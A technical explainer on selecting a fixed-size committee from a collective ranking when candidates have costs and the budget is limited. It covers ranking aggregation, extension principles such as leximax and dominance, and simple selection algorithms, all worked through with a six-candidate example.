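# Choosing a committee of fixed size from a collective ranking when candidates have costs and the budget is limited

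## The problem and the terms it uses

Committee selection under a budget is a problem in social choice theory, the study of how groups turn their members' preferences into one decision. A group has to fill a fixed number of places from a longer list of candidates, which its members' votes have ranked. Each candidate also costs something, and the group can spend only so much. If every candidate were free, the group would fill the places from the top of the ranking. But the top candidates may together cost more than the budget, and the group then needs a way to decide which of the committees it can afford is best.

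Candidates can be people or things. A department filling three posts from one salary budget has this problem, and so does an airline choosing exactly twenty films for its long flights when each film has a different fee. *Properties of Multiwinner Voting Rules* (Elkind, Faliszewski and colleagues, 2015) includes both job applicants and in-flight films among its examples, and the theory treats them the same way.

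### The formal problem

Each of n voters ranks all m candidates, and a counting method combines these rankings into a *collective ranking*, a single ordering of the candidates. All voters count equally. Each candidate c has a *cost* w(c), the part of the budget that c uses up if chosen. The group fixes the number of committee places, k, and the *budget*, W, before it chooses.

A *committee* is a set of exactly k candidates. Its cost is the sum of its members' costs, and it is *affordable* if that sum is at most the budget W. The task is to find the best affordable committee, using the collective ranking as the only evidence of how good the candidates are. Leftover money has no value, so a committee that costs 7 is no better for being cheaper than one that costs 10 if both are affordable.

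An affordable committee exists if and only if the k cheapest candidates cost at most W in total. If they cost more, the group has to find more money or choose a smaller committee. Otherwise, there are usually many affordable committees.

The number of possible committees grows very fast, from 20 when choosing three of six candidates to 30,045,015 when choosing ten of thirty. Voters therefore rank single candidates instead of committees. Aziz, Lang and Monnot (2018), in *Computing and Testing Pareto Optimal Committees*, call it practically infeasible to ask people for their preferences over so many sets. Listing and comparing every committee is also impractical for larger elections.

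The votes determine the ranking, and the choice of committee then depends only on the ranking and the costs. The same ranking therefore leads to the same committee whether all 100 voters agree on it or it results from a 60 to 40 vote.

### Six candidates and ten units of money

Suppose six candidates, a to f, compete for three places (k = 3) and the budget is 10. The 100 voters form two camps with exactly opposite views.

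| Candidate | Cost | Place given by 60 voters | Place given by 40 voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 6 | 1 | 6 |
| b | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| c | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| d | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| e | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| f | 1 | 6 | 1 |

The collective ranking is a b c d e f, for reasons explained in the next part. Cost falls in the same order, with a the most expensive and f the cheapest, so quality and cost conflict as much as they can. The top three, a, b and c, cost 6 + 5 + 4 = 15, which is 50% over the budget. If the smaller camp were the larger one, the ranking would be reversed and its top three would cost 6, which is within the budget.

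Exactly half of the 20 possible committees are affordable. The six candidates together cost 21. Any committee of three leaves three others behind, and the two groups of three cost 21 between them, so one of the two must cost 10 or less and the other 11 or more. The 20 committees form ten such pairs, and each pair contains one affordable committee:

| Affordable committee | Places of its members in the ranking | Cost |
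|---|---|---|
| a, d, f | 1, 4, 6 | 10 |
| b, c, f | 2, 3, 6 | 10 |
| b, d, e | 2, 4, 5 | 10 |
| a, e, f | 1, 5, 6 | 9 |
| b, d, f | 2, 4, 6 | 9 |
| c, d, e | 3, 4, 5 | 9 |
| b, e, f | 2, 5, 6 | 8 |
| c, d, f | 3, 4, 6 | 8 |
| c, e, f | 3, 5, 6 | 7 |
| d, e, f | 4, 5, 6 | 6 |

Some of these ten committees are easy to compare. The committees {b, c, f} and {b, d, f} differ in a single member, and c ranks above d, so a group that trusts its ranking will prefer {b, c, f}. The committees {a, d, f} and {b, c, f} are harder to compare. Both contain f and both cost 10, so the choice is between a with d and b with c. The ranking places a above b, which favours the first committee, and c above d, which favours the second. Because a ranking gives only the order of the candidates, it doesn't show whether the gain from replacing b with a is larger than the loss from replacing c with d. To decide, the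 group needs a rule for turning an order of candidates into a comparison of committees, which the literature calls an extension principle.

### How the votes become one ranking

In the 1770s, two French mathematicians, Jean-Charles de Borda and the Marquis de Condorcet, proposed different ways to count ranked ballots (Flanigan and Volić 2026, *The New Mathematics of Democracy*). Others had described both methods before them. In Borda's method, with m candidates, first place on a ballot earns m − 1 points, second place m − 2, and so on down to 0 for last place. With the six candidates here, the points are 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0.

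| Candidate | Points from the 60 | Points from the 40 | Borda total |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 60 × 5 = 300 | 40 × 0 = 0 | 300 |
| b | 60 × 4 = 240 | 40 × 1 = 40 | 280 |
| c | 60 × 3 = 180 | 40 × 2 = 80 | 260 |
| d | 60 × 2 = 120 | 40 × 3 = 120 | 240 |
| e | 60 × 1 = 60 | 40 × 4 = 160 | 220 |
| f | 60 × 0 = 0 | 40 × 5 = 200 | 200 |

Condorcet's approach compares candidates two at a time, and the one that more voters prefer wins. In the example, the alphabetically earlier candidate wins all 15 pairs by 60 to 40. So a beats everyone, b beats everyone except a, and so on, which gives the order a b c d e f, the same as Borda's.

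Majority preferences between pairs of candidates can form a cycle. If one voter ranks x y z, another y z x and a third z x y, then x beats y, y beats z and z beats x, each by two votes to one, and no ranking agrees with all three majorities. The method that John Kemeny introduced in 1959 deals with such cycles by selecting the ranking with the smallest total distance to the ballots, where the distance between two rankings is the number of pairs of candidates that they put in opposite order. Peters (2026), in *Kemeny Rank Aggregation is NP-Hard for Three Voters*, describes it as probably the most famous method for combining rankings.

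The ranking a b c d e f agrees completely with the 60 voters and disagrees with each of the other 40 on all 15 pairs, for a total of 40 × 15 = 600 disagreements. Reversing one pair removes 40 disagreements and adds 60, so the total rises by 20. Madarasi (2026) proves in *The Complexity of Kemeny Aggregation with Three Rankings* that the total is always a fixed amount plus the majority's margin for each pair on which the ranking goes against the majority. In this example, a ranking that contradicts t majorities has a total of 600 + 20t. Only a b c d e f has t = 0, so it is the unique Kemeny ranking.

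In general the method is hard to compute. Even the six candidates allow 720 orders, and finding the best one is NP-hard. Computer scientists know no algorithm that solves every case in reasonable time as the number of candidates grows, and most believe that none exists. The problem is easy with one or two voters, but Dwork and colleagues proved in 2001 that it is already hard with four. The case of three voters stayed open until July 2026, when Peters proved it hard with a construction that OpenAI's model GPT 5.6 Sol Ultra had found. Madarasi proved the same result independently. The problem is therefore hard for every fixed number of voters from three up.

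The difficulty comes from cycles. Madarasi shows that if more than two thirds of the voters agree on every pair, the majorities cannot form a cycle, and their order is the unique Kemeny ranking, which a computer can find quickly. This result does not cover the example, where 60 per cent agree. The example is easy only because its two camps happen to produce no cycle.

Borda's and Kemeny's methods can also rank candidates differently, which can change the committee even when costs are ignored. Flanigan and Volić give an example with eleven voters and four candidates, here called p, q, r and s. One voter ranks them p r q s, one ranks them p r s q, four rank them r p q s, and five rank them q s p r. Borda's method gives q 20 points, p 19, r 16 and s 11. But p beats each of the others head to head, r beats q and s, and q beats s, so the Kemeny ranking is p r q s. For a committee of two, Borda's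 ranking elects p and q, and Kemeny's elects p and r.

With the same ballots, whether an unaffordable candidate stays on the list can decide who comes first among the affordable ones. Suppose that s costs more than the whole budget and so could never win a place. If the organisers remove s before the count, the Borda totals become 13 for p and 10 each for q and r, and q loses the first place it held while s was on the list. Kemeny's order of p, r and q is the same with or without s here, but in other cases removing a candidate can change the order of the rest. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that, with three or more candidates, no method of combining voters' rankings into one ranking can meet all three of these conditions: respect every unanimous preference, avoid making one voter a dictator, and order any two candidates solely by how voters rank those two. Borda's and Kemeny's methods meet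 the first two conditions, so they must sometimes break the third.

### Best-k rules

A *best-k rule* is a voting rule that elects the first k candidates of a collective ranking. More precisely, Elkind and colleagues call a rule best-k if there is one method of making rankings such that, for every k, the winning committees are exactly the sets of top k candidates in the rankings it returns. If the method returns several tied rankings, several committees may tie too. Electing the k candidates with the highest Borda totals is a best-k rule, and so is electing the first k candidates of a Kemeny ranking.

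Some familiar rules fail the requirement that one ranking serve for every k. Under Bloc, each voter names k favourites and the k candidates with the most mentions win. On the eleven ballots above, when k = 1, Bloc elects q, the favourite of five voters. When k = 2, it elects p and r, with six mentions each, over q and s, with five each. No ranking can have q first and also have p and r as its top two, so Bloc is not a best-k rule.

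Under a best-k rule, whoever wins a place when there are k places keeps it when there are k + 1, and Elkind and colleagues count this among the important requirements for drawing up a shortlist. A budget removes this guarantee, even if the underlying ranking is impeccable. In the six-candidate example, a single place goes to a. Two places go to a and c, because the pair a and b costs 11, which is over budget, and every other affordable pair is worse than a and c in at least one place and better in neither. With three places, a and c cannot both stay, since even the cheapest third member, f, brings the cost to 11. With four places, the only affordable committee is {c, d, e, f}, which leaves out a, the top-ranked candidate. So a group that expects to add places later cannot assume that the people it has already chosen will still belong to the best committee it can afford.

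### When one shared ranking is a sensible input

The rest of this report assumes that the group is right to rely on its ranking, which depends on what the committee is for. *Multiwinner Voting* (Faliszewski, Skowron and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes elections that aim for excellence, diversity or proportional representation. In an excellence-based election, the voters act as judges, and the aim is to pick the individuals of the highest quality, each on their own merits. If two candidates are nearly identical, both should get in or neither should, unless they fall at the cutoff. A single ranking suits this purpose well, because the quality of one member does not depend on who the others are.

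Two candidates of equal quality may have different costs, and the budget may cover only the cheaper one. A group that combines a ranking with a budget should make sure that voters judged quality alone. If voters marked expensive candidates down, cost counts twice, once in the ranking and again in the budget.

A ranking of single candidates cannot express what makes a committee diverse, because the value of one member depends on who the others are. Faliszewski and colleagues use the example of fire stations: the city centre may be the best site for a single station, but nobody wants all the stations there. Proportional representation is also hard to get from one ranking. The aim is for each member to represent about n/k voters, or about 33 in the running example, so the 40 voters of the smaller camp would have a claim to one of the three places. The ranking a b c d e f gives them none, because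 its top three are the candidates they like least. The affordable committee {a, d, f} includes their favourite, f, but only because f is cheap.

The ranking ignores the smaller camp because Kemeny's method, like majority rule, orders every pair as the larger camp prefers. *The Squared Kemeny Rule for Averaging Rankings* (Lederer, Peters and Wąs, 2024) studies a variant that minimises the sum of the squared distances, which behaves more like an average. In the example, a ranking that differs from a b c d e f on t pairs differs from the opposite ranking on 15 − t, so the rule minimises 60t² + 40(15 − t)², which is smallest at t = 6. The chosen rankings therefore agree with the smaller camp on 6 of the 15 pairs, or 40 per cent, which equals that camp's share of the voters.

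This still does not guarantee that camp a place on a committee of three. Of the 720 possible rankings, 90 differ from a b c d e f on six pairs, and all of them tie. One is f a b c e d, which puts f at the top, but another is c b a f e d, which still has a, b and c in the first three places. A ranking that is fair to both camps overall can therefore be unfair to one of them in its top three places. Lederer and colleagues considered the stronger requirement that the top candidates form a proportional committee wherever the ranking is cut off, but found it unclear how to apply this to ranked ballots. In 2024 nobody knew whether the usual proportionality conditions are compatible with keeping all earlier winners as the committee grows, which any committee read off a single ranking must do. To represent groups under a budget, it is therefore safer to go back to the voters' own rankings than to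 repair the collective one.

### Two neighbouring problems

Committee selection under a budget limits both the number of members and their total cost, and each constraint has its own large literature. *Approval-Based Multiwinner Voting with Candidate Qualities* (2026) contrasts participatory budgeting, where costs limit what a group may select, with multiwinner voting, where any set of the right size is allowed.

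If every candidate costs the same amount t, every committee of k candidates costs k × t. If that is within the budget, the group can take its top k, as in an ordinary best-k election. Otherwise, no committee is affordable. The budget can therefore lead the group to choose a different committee only when candidates' costs differ and the top k cost too much.

The other neighbouring problem is participatory budgeting, in which residents vote on which projects a public budget will fund, and the number of projects is usually open. Rey and Maly (2023), in *The (Computational) Social Choice Take on Indivisible Participatory Budgeting*, define an instance by a set of projects, a positive cost for each and a budget limit, and allow as an outcome any set of projects whose total cost is within the limit. They point out that if every project costs one unit and the limit is a whole number, the problem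 corresponds to a multiwinner election. The limit then only caps the number of winners, but the match is exact if the group also spends the whole budget.

In the six-candidate example, 32 of the 64 possible sets, counting the empty set, cost 10 or less, and only ten of the 32 have three members. The others include {a, c} and {c, d, e, f}, which both cost exactly 10. To compare these two, the group has to decide whether d, e and f together make up for losing a, and the ranking of single candidates helps even less with that than it did with {a, d, f} and {b, c, f}. Fixing the number of members restricts the group's choice, but it also makes a ranking more useful, because two committees of the same size can at least be compared member by member, best against best and so on down to worst against worst.

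However, Elkind and colleagues note that a rule that must return exactly k winners sometimes has to elect candidates whom every voter ranks below someone else, and they mention the alternative of allowing up to k. This requirement is more of a drawback under a budget, because filling the last place may mean replacing a better candidate with a cheaper one. A group that could leave one of its three places empty might well prefer {a, c} to any committee in the table of ten.

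If the candidates have numerical scores and the group wants the highest total score within the budget, it faces the *knapsack problem*, a standard optimisation problem of choosing items with the greatest total value while keeping their total weight within a limit. Fixing the committee size at k adds a second condition, called a cardinality constraint. Choosing from a collective ranking differs from the standard problem because the ranking provides only an order, not scores.

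### Where the problem came from

Christian Klamler, Ulrich Pferschy and Stefan Ruzika combined the two sides of the problem, first at a 2009 conference on algorithmic decision theory and then in a journal article, *Committee selection under weight constraints* (2012). They explain that choosing k members from m candidates is a typical question of social choice theory, while the limit on total cost comes from operations research, the mathematics of planning and allocation. The article studies reasonable ways to rank sets of candidates and gives efficient algorithms for finding the best committee under them. Aziz and colleagues classify it as the case of a single agent. This is accurate because once the group has one ranking, the mathematics is the same as for one person with that ranking and a limited budget.

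The MaRDI portal, a catalogue of mathematical publications, lists only ten works that cite Klamler and colleagues, including their own conference paper. Two of the others change the problem in useful ways. *Committee Selection with a Weight Constraint Based on a Pairwise Dominance Relation* (Delort, Spanjaard and Weng, 2011) starts from candidates sorted into ordered classes, which is less information than a full ranking, and looks for all the preferred committees, where Klamler and colleagues look for a single best one. *Electing a committee with dominance constraints* (Ianovski, 2020) keeps the ranking but replaces the budget with rules about membership, such as a minimum number of seats for one group or a balance between two parties. Ianovski starts from the same difficulty, that the voting rule has chosen a committee that isn't allowed, and a rule designed to name winners gives no second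 choice. He observes that the answer seems obvious for rules that add up scores, since the group can take the permitted committee with the highest total. A best-k rule supplies only an order, so someone first has to define what makes one committee better than another.

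## How a ranking of candidates becomes a ranking of committees

Economists needed extension principles before anyone attached costs to the candidates. A college, for example, ranks its applicants one by one but admits a whole class, so it has to compare sets to say which class it prefers. *Ranking Sets of Objects* (Barberà, Bossert and Pattanaik, 2001) surveys this work. Its opening example shows that if x is better than y, there are still six ways to order the sets {x}, {y} and {x, y}, and it gives a sensible interpretation of each.

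When all committees have k members, nobody has to decide whether an extra member is a gain or a burden. The group still has to decide whether a better member in one place makes up for a worse member in another, as when comparing {a, d, f} with {b, c, f}.

### The main principles

The simplest principles compare committees by a single member. *Best member only* ranks committees by their highest-ranked member. In the six-candidate example, {a, d, f} and {a, e, f} tie for first place because no other affordable committee contains a. *Worst member only* ranks committees by their lowest-ranked member. {b, d, e} and {c, d, e} then tie for first place because every other affordable committee contains f. Both ties are unsatisfactory. For instance, {a, d, f} differs from {a, e, f} only in having d instead of e, and d ranks higher.

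*Leximax* and *leximin* break these ties by comparing more members. Leximax compares the committees' best members, then their second-best, and so on until there is a difference. Leximin starts with the worst members and works upwards. Leximax chooses {a, d, f} because d ranks above e. Leximin chooses {b, d, e}, which has the same two worst members as {c, d, e}, because b ranks above c.

A group can also give each candidate a *score*, higher for those ranked higher, and compare committees by their totals. With evenly spaced scores of 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0, three committees tie for the highest total, 7.

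| Affordable committee | Places in the ranking | Position under leximax | Position under leximin | Total of evenly spaced scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, d, f | 1, 4, 6 | 1 | 4 | 7 |
| a, e, f | 1, 5, 6 | 2 | 7 | 6 |
| b, c, f | 2, 3, 6 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| b, d, e | 2, 4, 5 | 4 | 1 | 7 |
| b, d, f | 2, 4, 6 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| b, e, f | 2, 5, 6 | 6 | 8 | 5 |
| c, d, e | 3, 4, 5 | 7 | 2 | 6 |
| c, d, f | 3, 4, 6 | 8 | 6 | 5 |
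| c, e, f | 3, 5, 6 | 9 | 9 | 4 |
| d, e, f | 4, 5, 6 | 10 | 10 | 3 |

*Dominance* is more cautious than any of these. One committee dominates another if its best member ranks at least as high as the other's best, its second-best at least as high as the other's second-best, and so on, with at least one strictly higher. Dominance decides 32 of the 45 pairs of the ten affordable committees. Three committees are undominated: {a, d, f}, {b, c, f} and {b, d, e}. Between any two of them, each has the higher-ranked member at some position, so dominance can't choose among them. A later part considers how many undominated committees larger elections can have.

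The literature usually calls this comparison the *responsive extension* and builds it from single replacements. In *Pareto-efficiency of ordinal multiwinner voting rules*, Lainé, Lang and colleagues (2025) call a committee an elementary improvement on another if it replaces one member with a higher-ranked outsider. They prefer one committee to another if a chain of such improvements leads from the second to the first. This gives the same comparison as dominance. If X dominates Y, we can turn Y into X by replacing Y's best member with X's best, then the second-best with the second-best, and so on, skipping the places where the two agree. Each newcomer ranks above the member who leaves and is not yet on the committee. For example, {d, e, f} becomes {a, e, f} and then {a, d, f}. Conversely, an elementary improvement never lowers the rank of the member in any place, so a chain of them always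 ends at a committee that dominates the first.

If X dominates Y, leximax prefers X, because X has the better member at the first place where they differ. But a leximax preference does not imply dominance. Leximax prefers {a, d, f} to {b, c, f}, although neither dominates the other. Lainé and colleagues state the implication backwards, so that a leximax preference always implies dominance. This appears to be a slip, since their own example with four candidates contradicts it. With the ranking a b c d and committees of two, leximax prefers {a, d} to {b, c}, but the responsive extension does not rank this pair. Their later results need the correct direction.

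If one committee dominates another, it also ranks higher under leximin, by the same argument starting from the worst member. So the best committee under leximax or leximin is always undominated. Comparing committees only by their best member, or only by their worst, doesn't guarantee this, because either rule can tie a committee with one that dominates it.

### Three equivalent tests

The member-by-member definition of dominance is easy to apply, but it doesn't show why a group should care about it. The reason is that dominance holds exactly when every reasonable scoring agrees. To cover ties as well, let X and Y be committees of k members chosen from m candidates, and consider three tests that X might pass against Y:

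- Members: for every place h from 1 to k, X's h-th best member ranks at least as high as Y's h-th best.
- Segments: for every t from 1 to m, X has at least as many members as Y among the first t candidates of the ranking.
- Scores: X's total is at least as high as Y's for every list of scores u₁ ≥ u₂ ≥ … ≥ uₘ, where uₚ is the score of the candidate at place p.

If X passes one of these tests, it passes all of them. N(X, t) is the number of members of X among the first t candidates.

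Suppose that X passes the members test and that Y has j members among the first t candidates. Then Y's j-th best member is among the first t. X's j-th best member ranks at least as high, so X also has at least j members among the first t. X therefore passes the segments test.

Conversely, suppose X passes the segments test, and let Y's h-th best member be in place t. Y has h members among the first t candidates, so X has at least h. X's h-th best member is then in place t or better, so X passes the members test.

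To get from segments to scores, break each score into steps. A candidate at place p earns the lowest score, uₘ, plus every step uₜ − uₜ₊₁ from t = p down to t = m − 1. The step at t therefore enters a committee's total once for each member at place t or higher, which is N(X, t) times:

total of X = k·uₘ + (u₁ − u₂)·N(X, 1) + (u₂ − u₃)·N(X, 2) + … + (uₘ₋₁ − uₘ)·N(X, m − 1)

The term k·uₘ is the same for both committees and no step is negative, so if X has at least as many members as Y in every top segment, X's total is at least as high as Y's.

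A committee that fails the segments test also fails the scores test. If X has fewer members than Y among the first t candidates for some t, then X has the lower total when those t candidates score 1 each and all the others score 0.

The result is essentially the same if scores must fall strictly from each place to the next, because one can add a very large number to the scores of the first t candidates and let the scores fall by 1 from place to place. *The {0,1}-knapsack problem with qualitative levels* (Schäfer, Dietz and colleagues, 2020) uses this construction in a related setting, where items have quality levels such as bad, medium and good, and sets may differ in size. There too, comparing segment counts gives the same result as requiring all scorings to agree. With strict scores, a committee that dominates another has a strictly higher total, so a committee with the highest total is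 never dominated.

The segment counts explain the three-way tie in the example. The table also includes {b, d, f}, which all three undominated committees dominate.

| Committee | Top 1 | Top 2 | Top 3 | Top 4 | Top 5 | Top 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, d, f | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| b, c, f | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| b, d, e | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| b, d, f | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

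Each undominated committee is one member ahead of {b, d, f} in exactly one column, so by the formula for totals, it beats {b, d, f} by the gap between two adjacent candidates' scores. That gap is between a and b for {a, d, f}, between c and d for {b, c, f}, and between e and f for {b, d, e}. The committee with the largest gap wins, and the gaps between b and c and between d and e make no difference. With scores of 10, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 for a to f, {a, d, f} wins with 12 points to 7 for each of the others. With 7, 6, 5, 2, 1 and 0, {b, c, f} wins with 11 points to 9 for each of the others. With 7, 6, 5, 4, 3 and 0, {b, d, e} wins with 13 points to 11 for each of the others.

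The candidates' Borda totals fall in steps of 20, so all three committees total 740. The part on maximising a total score covers whether vote totals are suitable as scores.

Leximax and leximin can both be produced by adding up scores, if the steps between scores are extreme. With scores of 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1, each score is larger than all the lower ones together, so ordering committees by their totals gives the leximax order. Scores of 31, 30, 28, 24, 16 and 0 give the leximin order, in which avoiding f matters more than any choice among the higher candidates. A group that adopts either principle is assuming differences this extreme. In a choice of three from thirty candidates, leximax ranks the candidates at places 1, 29 and 30 above those at places 2, 3 and 4, while leximin ranks those at places 27, 28 and 29 above those at places 1, 2 and 30.

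### What the axioms force

A group can choose a principle indirectly, by listing conditions that any good comparison should meet and seeing which principles meet them. The main result of this kind for committees of fixed size, in Bossert's (1995) *Preference Extension Rules for Ranking Sets of Alternatives with a Fixed Cardinality*, uses two conditions.

*Responsiveness* applies to committees that differ in one member. If a committee replaces x with an outsider y, the new committee is better if y ranks above x and worse if y ranks below x. This rules out best member only and worst member only, because a replacement sometimes makes no difference under them. All responsive principles agree on committees that differ in one member. They also respect dominance, because a chain of such replacements leads from a dominated committee to the one that dominates it. *Strategy-Proof Set-Valued Choice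 on Single-Dipped Domains* (2026) uses this for options arranged along a line, where a group chooses a stretch of fixed length. Moving the stretch by one position drops an option at one end and adds one at the other, so neighbouring stretches compare the same way under every responsive principle.

*Neutrality* requires that candidates' names don't matter. If we replace candidates in two committees and every member of one still ranks the same way relative to every member of the other, the comparison must have the same result. This also makes the distances between candidates irrelevant. Evenly spaced scores violate neutrality in the six-candidate example, where they give a tie between {a, d, f} and {b, c, f}. Like d, e ranks below b and c and above f, so neutrality requires a tie between {a, e, f} and {b, c, f} as well, but their totals are 6 and 7. A group that thinks it matters how far d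 is above e should therefore reject neutrality, while a group that has only an order and doesn't want to infer distances from it has reason to accept it.

Bossert's theorem applies to orderings that compare every pair of committees, allow ties and contain no cycles. Given at least 2k + 1 candidates, such an ordering meets both conditions if and only if it is a *lexicographic rank-ordered rule*. A rule of this kind compares two committees place by place in a fixed order, such as second-best, then worst, then best, and ranks higher the committee with the better member at the first place where they differ. Leximax and leximin are the two best-known examples. For committees of three there are six rules, one for each order of the three places. In the example, the two rules that start with the best member choose {a, d, f}, the two that start with the second-best choose {b, c, f}, and the two that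 start with the worst choose {b, d, e}, so the axioms don't rule out any of the three undominated committees.

A smaller case shows why the number of candidates matters. With the ranking a b c d and committees of two, responsiveness settles every comparison except {a, d} against {b, c}. An ordering that ties those two meets both conditions, but it isn't lexicographic, because lexicographic rules never tie different committees. If a fifth candidate, e, is added at the bottom, neutrality extends the tie to {a, e} and {b, c}, because e, like d, ranks below b and c. Then {a, d} and {a, e} must also tie, which contradicts responsiveness because d ranks above e.

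With k = 3 the theorem needs seven candidates. The running example has only six, and Barberà and colleagues note that the theorem is false for numbers that small. Adding a seventh candidate who costs 11 and whom every voter ranks last would make the theorem apply to the example without changing which committees are affordable.

Bossert's conditions apply to one committee size at a time. *Fixed-cardinality responsiveness*, a stronger condition that Ianovski takes from the work of Kurihara, links different sizes. If X and Y have the same size and X is at least as good as Y, X must remain at least as good when the same outsiders are added to both. Sums of scores satisfy this condition because the newcomers add the same amount to both totals. Leximax also satisfies it. X and Y have the same members down to the first difference, and newcomers ranked above that point take the same positions in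 both lists. At the first difference, X still has the better member, whether the opposite member belongs to Y or is a newcomer. The same argument works for leximin, starting from the worst members.

Ianovski's counterexample is the rule that compares second-best members first. With the ranking a b c d e, it prefers {c, d} to {a, e}, because d is better than e. Adding b to both committees reverses the preference, because the second-best member of {b, c, d} is c and the second-best member of {a, b, e} is b. Ianovski uses the condition in an algorithm for committees under membership rules. It matters for any method that builds a committee out of smaller ones, since the better of two partial committees should stay better when the same members are added to both. The condition counts against rules that compare middle members first, and hence against a lexicographic argument for {b, c, f}, but {b,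 c, f} still wins under any scores with a large enough drop from c to d.

A ranking of committees can behave consistently when members join or leave and still not come from adding up members' scores. Sertel and Slinko show this in *Ranking Committees, Income Streams or Multisets*, which allows several members of the same kind, as when a voter cares only about how many seats each party wins. With three parties, every consistent order comes from scores. With four parties and two seats, there are twelve consistent orders without ties, and two of them don't come from scores. For example, if the parties are numbered 1 to 4 from best to worst, a voter might prefer {1, 3} to {2, 2}, {2, 4} to {3, 3}, and {2, 3} to {1, 4}. If uᵢ is the score of party i, the first two preferences mean that u₁ + u₃ > 2u₂ and u₂ + u₄ > 2u₃. Adding them gives u₁ + u₄ > u₂ + u₃, which contradicts the third.

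Sertel and Slinko prove that neither of the two exceptional orders extends consistently to three seats, and that with four or more parties only orders that come from scores extend to every larger size. This is a mild objection for a group that will choose only one committee, but a group that wants the same standard for committees of any size has a good reason to use scores, or a principle such as leximax that scores can reproduce.

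### Why the fixed size helps

If committees may differ in size, some natural conditions for ranking them contradict each other. *Automated Search for Impossibility Theorems in Social Choice Theory* (2014) sets out the best-known result of this kind, which Kannai and Peleg proved in 1984. With at least six ranked objects, no ordering of all the non-empty sets meets two conditions. The first is that adding an object better than everything in a set improves the set, and adding one worse than everything in it worsens the set. The second is that if one set is strictly better than another, adding the same new object to both doesn't reverse the preference.

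The proof uses only the six candidates a to f, ranked from best to worst. The two conditions together make every set exactly as good as the pair formed by its best and worst members, so adding members between those two changes nothing. If {b, e} is better than {d}, then adding a to both sets makes {a, b, e} at least as good as {a, d}. Filling in the members between makes {a, b, c, d, e} at least as good as {a, b, c, d}. This is impossible, because the larger set only adds e, which is worse than the rest. So {d} must be at least as good as {b, e}. Since {c} is better than {d}, it is also better than {b, e}. Adding f to both makes {c, f} at least as good as {b, e, f}, and filling in makes {c, d, e, f} at least as good as {b, c, d, e, f}. But the larger set only adds b, which is better than the rest, so this is impossible too, and no ranking of sets can satisfy both conditions.

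The condition about better and worse additions compares sets of different sizes, so it never applies among committees of exactly k members, and the contradiction disappears. Leximax, for example, satisfies independence of additions for sets of equal size, but not when sizes differ. Kamwa and Merlin (2018), in *Coincidence of Condorcet Committees*, extend leximax to sets of all sizes by preferring the smaller set when its list of members runs out first. For a ranking a b c, this gives the order {a}, {a, b}, {a, b, c}, {a, c}, {b}, {b, c}, {c}. Here {a} is better than {a, b}, but after c joins both, {a, b, c} is better than {a, c}. The paper lists independence of additions among the properties of leximax, although its own order of the sets contains this exception.

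That list would also be an odd basis for spending a budget, since it ranks {a} above {a, b, c}. Such an ordering suits sets in which an extra member can do harm. In participatory budgeting an extra project is usually welcome, so a city using leximax needs a different convention for comparing sets of unequal size. No convention is needed when k is fixed.

### What the committee is for

Barberà and colleagues distinguish sets whose members the group receives together, sets from which the group later chooses one member, and sets from which chance picks one. An elected committee usually belongs to the first kind, as do three people hired from one salary budget. If each member contributes separately, so that replacing someone with a better candidate always helps, responsiveness is the right condition and the group can safely reject dominated committees. If members' contributions depend on each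 other, rejecting dominated committees can be a mistake. For example, if d is the only candidate who can read a balance sheet, replacing d with c may leave a worse committee even though c ranks higher.

The joint reading supports choosing among undominated committees by adding up their members' scores, provided that the group can say how much better one candidate is than the next. Lainé and colleagues describe the responsive extension as the counterpart of additive scores for people who have only a ranking. A group without scores can stop at dominance and discuss the few committees that remain, or adopt leximax or leximin as a convention. The next part explains Klamler and colleagues' algorithms for several such principles.

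The best member matters most when the group will end up using only one. Suppose a company pays for three finalists to travel to an interview and then hires the best one who accepts. If every finalist is certain to accept, best member only is the right principle, and d and f add nothing to a. If finalists may drop out, the others matter as reserves. Let each drop out independently with probability q, and use the evenly spaced scores of 5 down to 0, with 0 for hiring nobody. The expected score of the person hired is then (1 − q)(5 + 2q) for {a, d, f}, (1 − q)(4 + 3q) for {b, c, f} and (1 − q)(4 + 2q + q²) for {b, d, e}. So {a, d, f} wins for every q below 1, although the plain totals tie. When q is very small, the comparison follows leximax for any strictly decreasing scores.

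Lainé and colleagues also report a common argument for judging a committee by its best member in elections: what counts for a voter is the best representative on the committee, or the nearest of several facilities. This argument relies on each voter's own ranking, so it loses its force once a single collective ranking replaces the votes. Judging by the best member alone then treats a as the best representative for all 100 voters, including the 40 who rank a last.

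The worst member matters most if one member could do great damage. Aziz, Lang and Monnot, in *Computing Pareto Optimal Committees*, give the example of a crucial decision that will fall to a single member, when the person judging the committee doesn't know which one and wants to avoid risk. Another example is a parent choosing a set of films for a child, where one unsuitable film may outweigh several good ones. If each member is equally likely to make the decision and the judge cares about the expected score, that score is a third of the committee's total, since every committee has three members, and the order is the same as for the sum of scores. Uncertainty about who will decide is therefore not enough reason to judge a committee only by its worst member. The judge must either be extremely cautious or believe that bad members do more harm than good members can repair.

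## Algorithms that compare committees member by member

When a rule compares committees one member at a time, an algorithm can find the best committee without listing them all, because it can settle the most important member before considering the rest. According to Aziz and colleagues, Klamler and colleagues compute the best committee for rules including best member only, worst member only and leximax. Short algorithms for these three rules, and for leximin, follow from the definitions.

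The algorithms below assume that the k cheapest candidates together cost at most W, since otherwise no committee is affordable. They also assume a ranking without ties, except in the part on ties. Running times are given in terms of m, the number of candidates. O(m) time grows at most in proportion to m, and O(m log m) time grows at most slightly faster.

### Best member only and worst member only

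For best member only, the group needs the highest-ranked candidate who can be on any affordable committee:

1. Subtract the total cost of the k − 1 cheapest candidates from W. The result is the cost ceiling.
2. Go down the ranking to the first candidate who costs no more than the ceiling.
3. Elect this candidate with the k − 1 cheapest of the others.

Every member needs k − 1 colleagues, who together cost at least as much as the k − 1 cheapest candidates. The ceiling on a member's cost is therefore the budget minus the cost of those k − 1 candidates. A candidate above the ceiling cannot belong to any affordable committee. A candidate at or below it can always serve with the k − 1 cheapest or, if already among them, in the committee of the k cheapest. The algorithm takes O(m) time for m candidates because it can find the cheapest ones without sorting the whole list.

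In the six-candidate example, e and f cost 3 together, so the ceiling is 7. Since a costs 6, the algorithm elects {a, e, f}.

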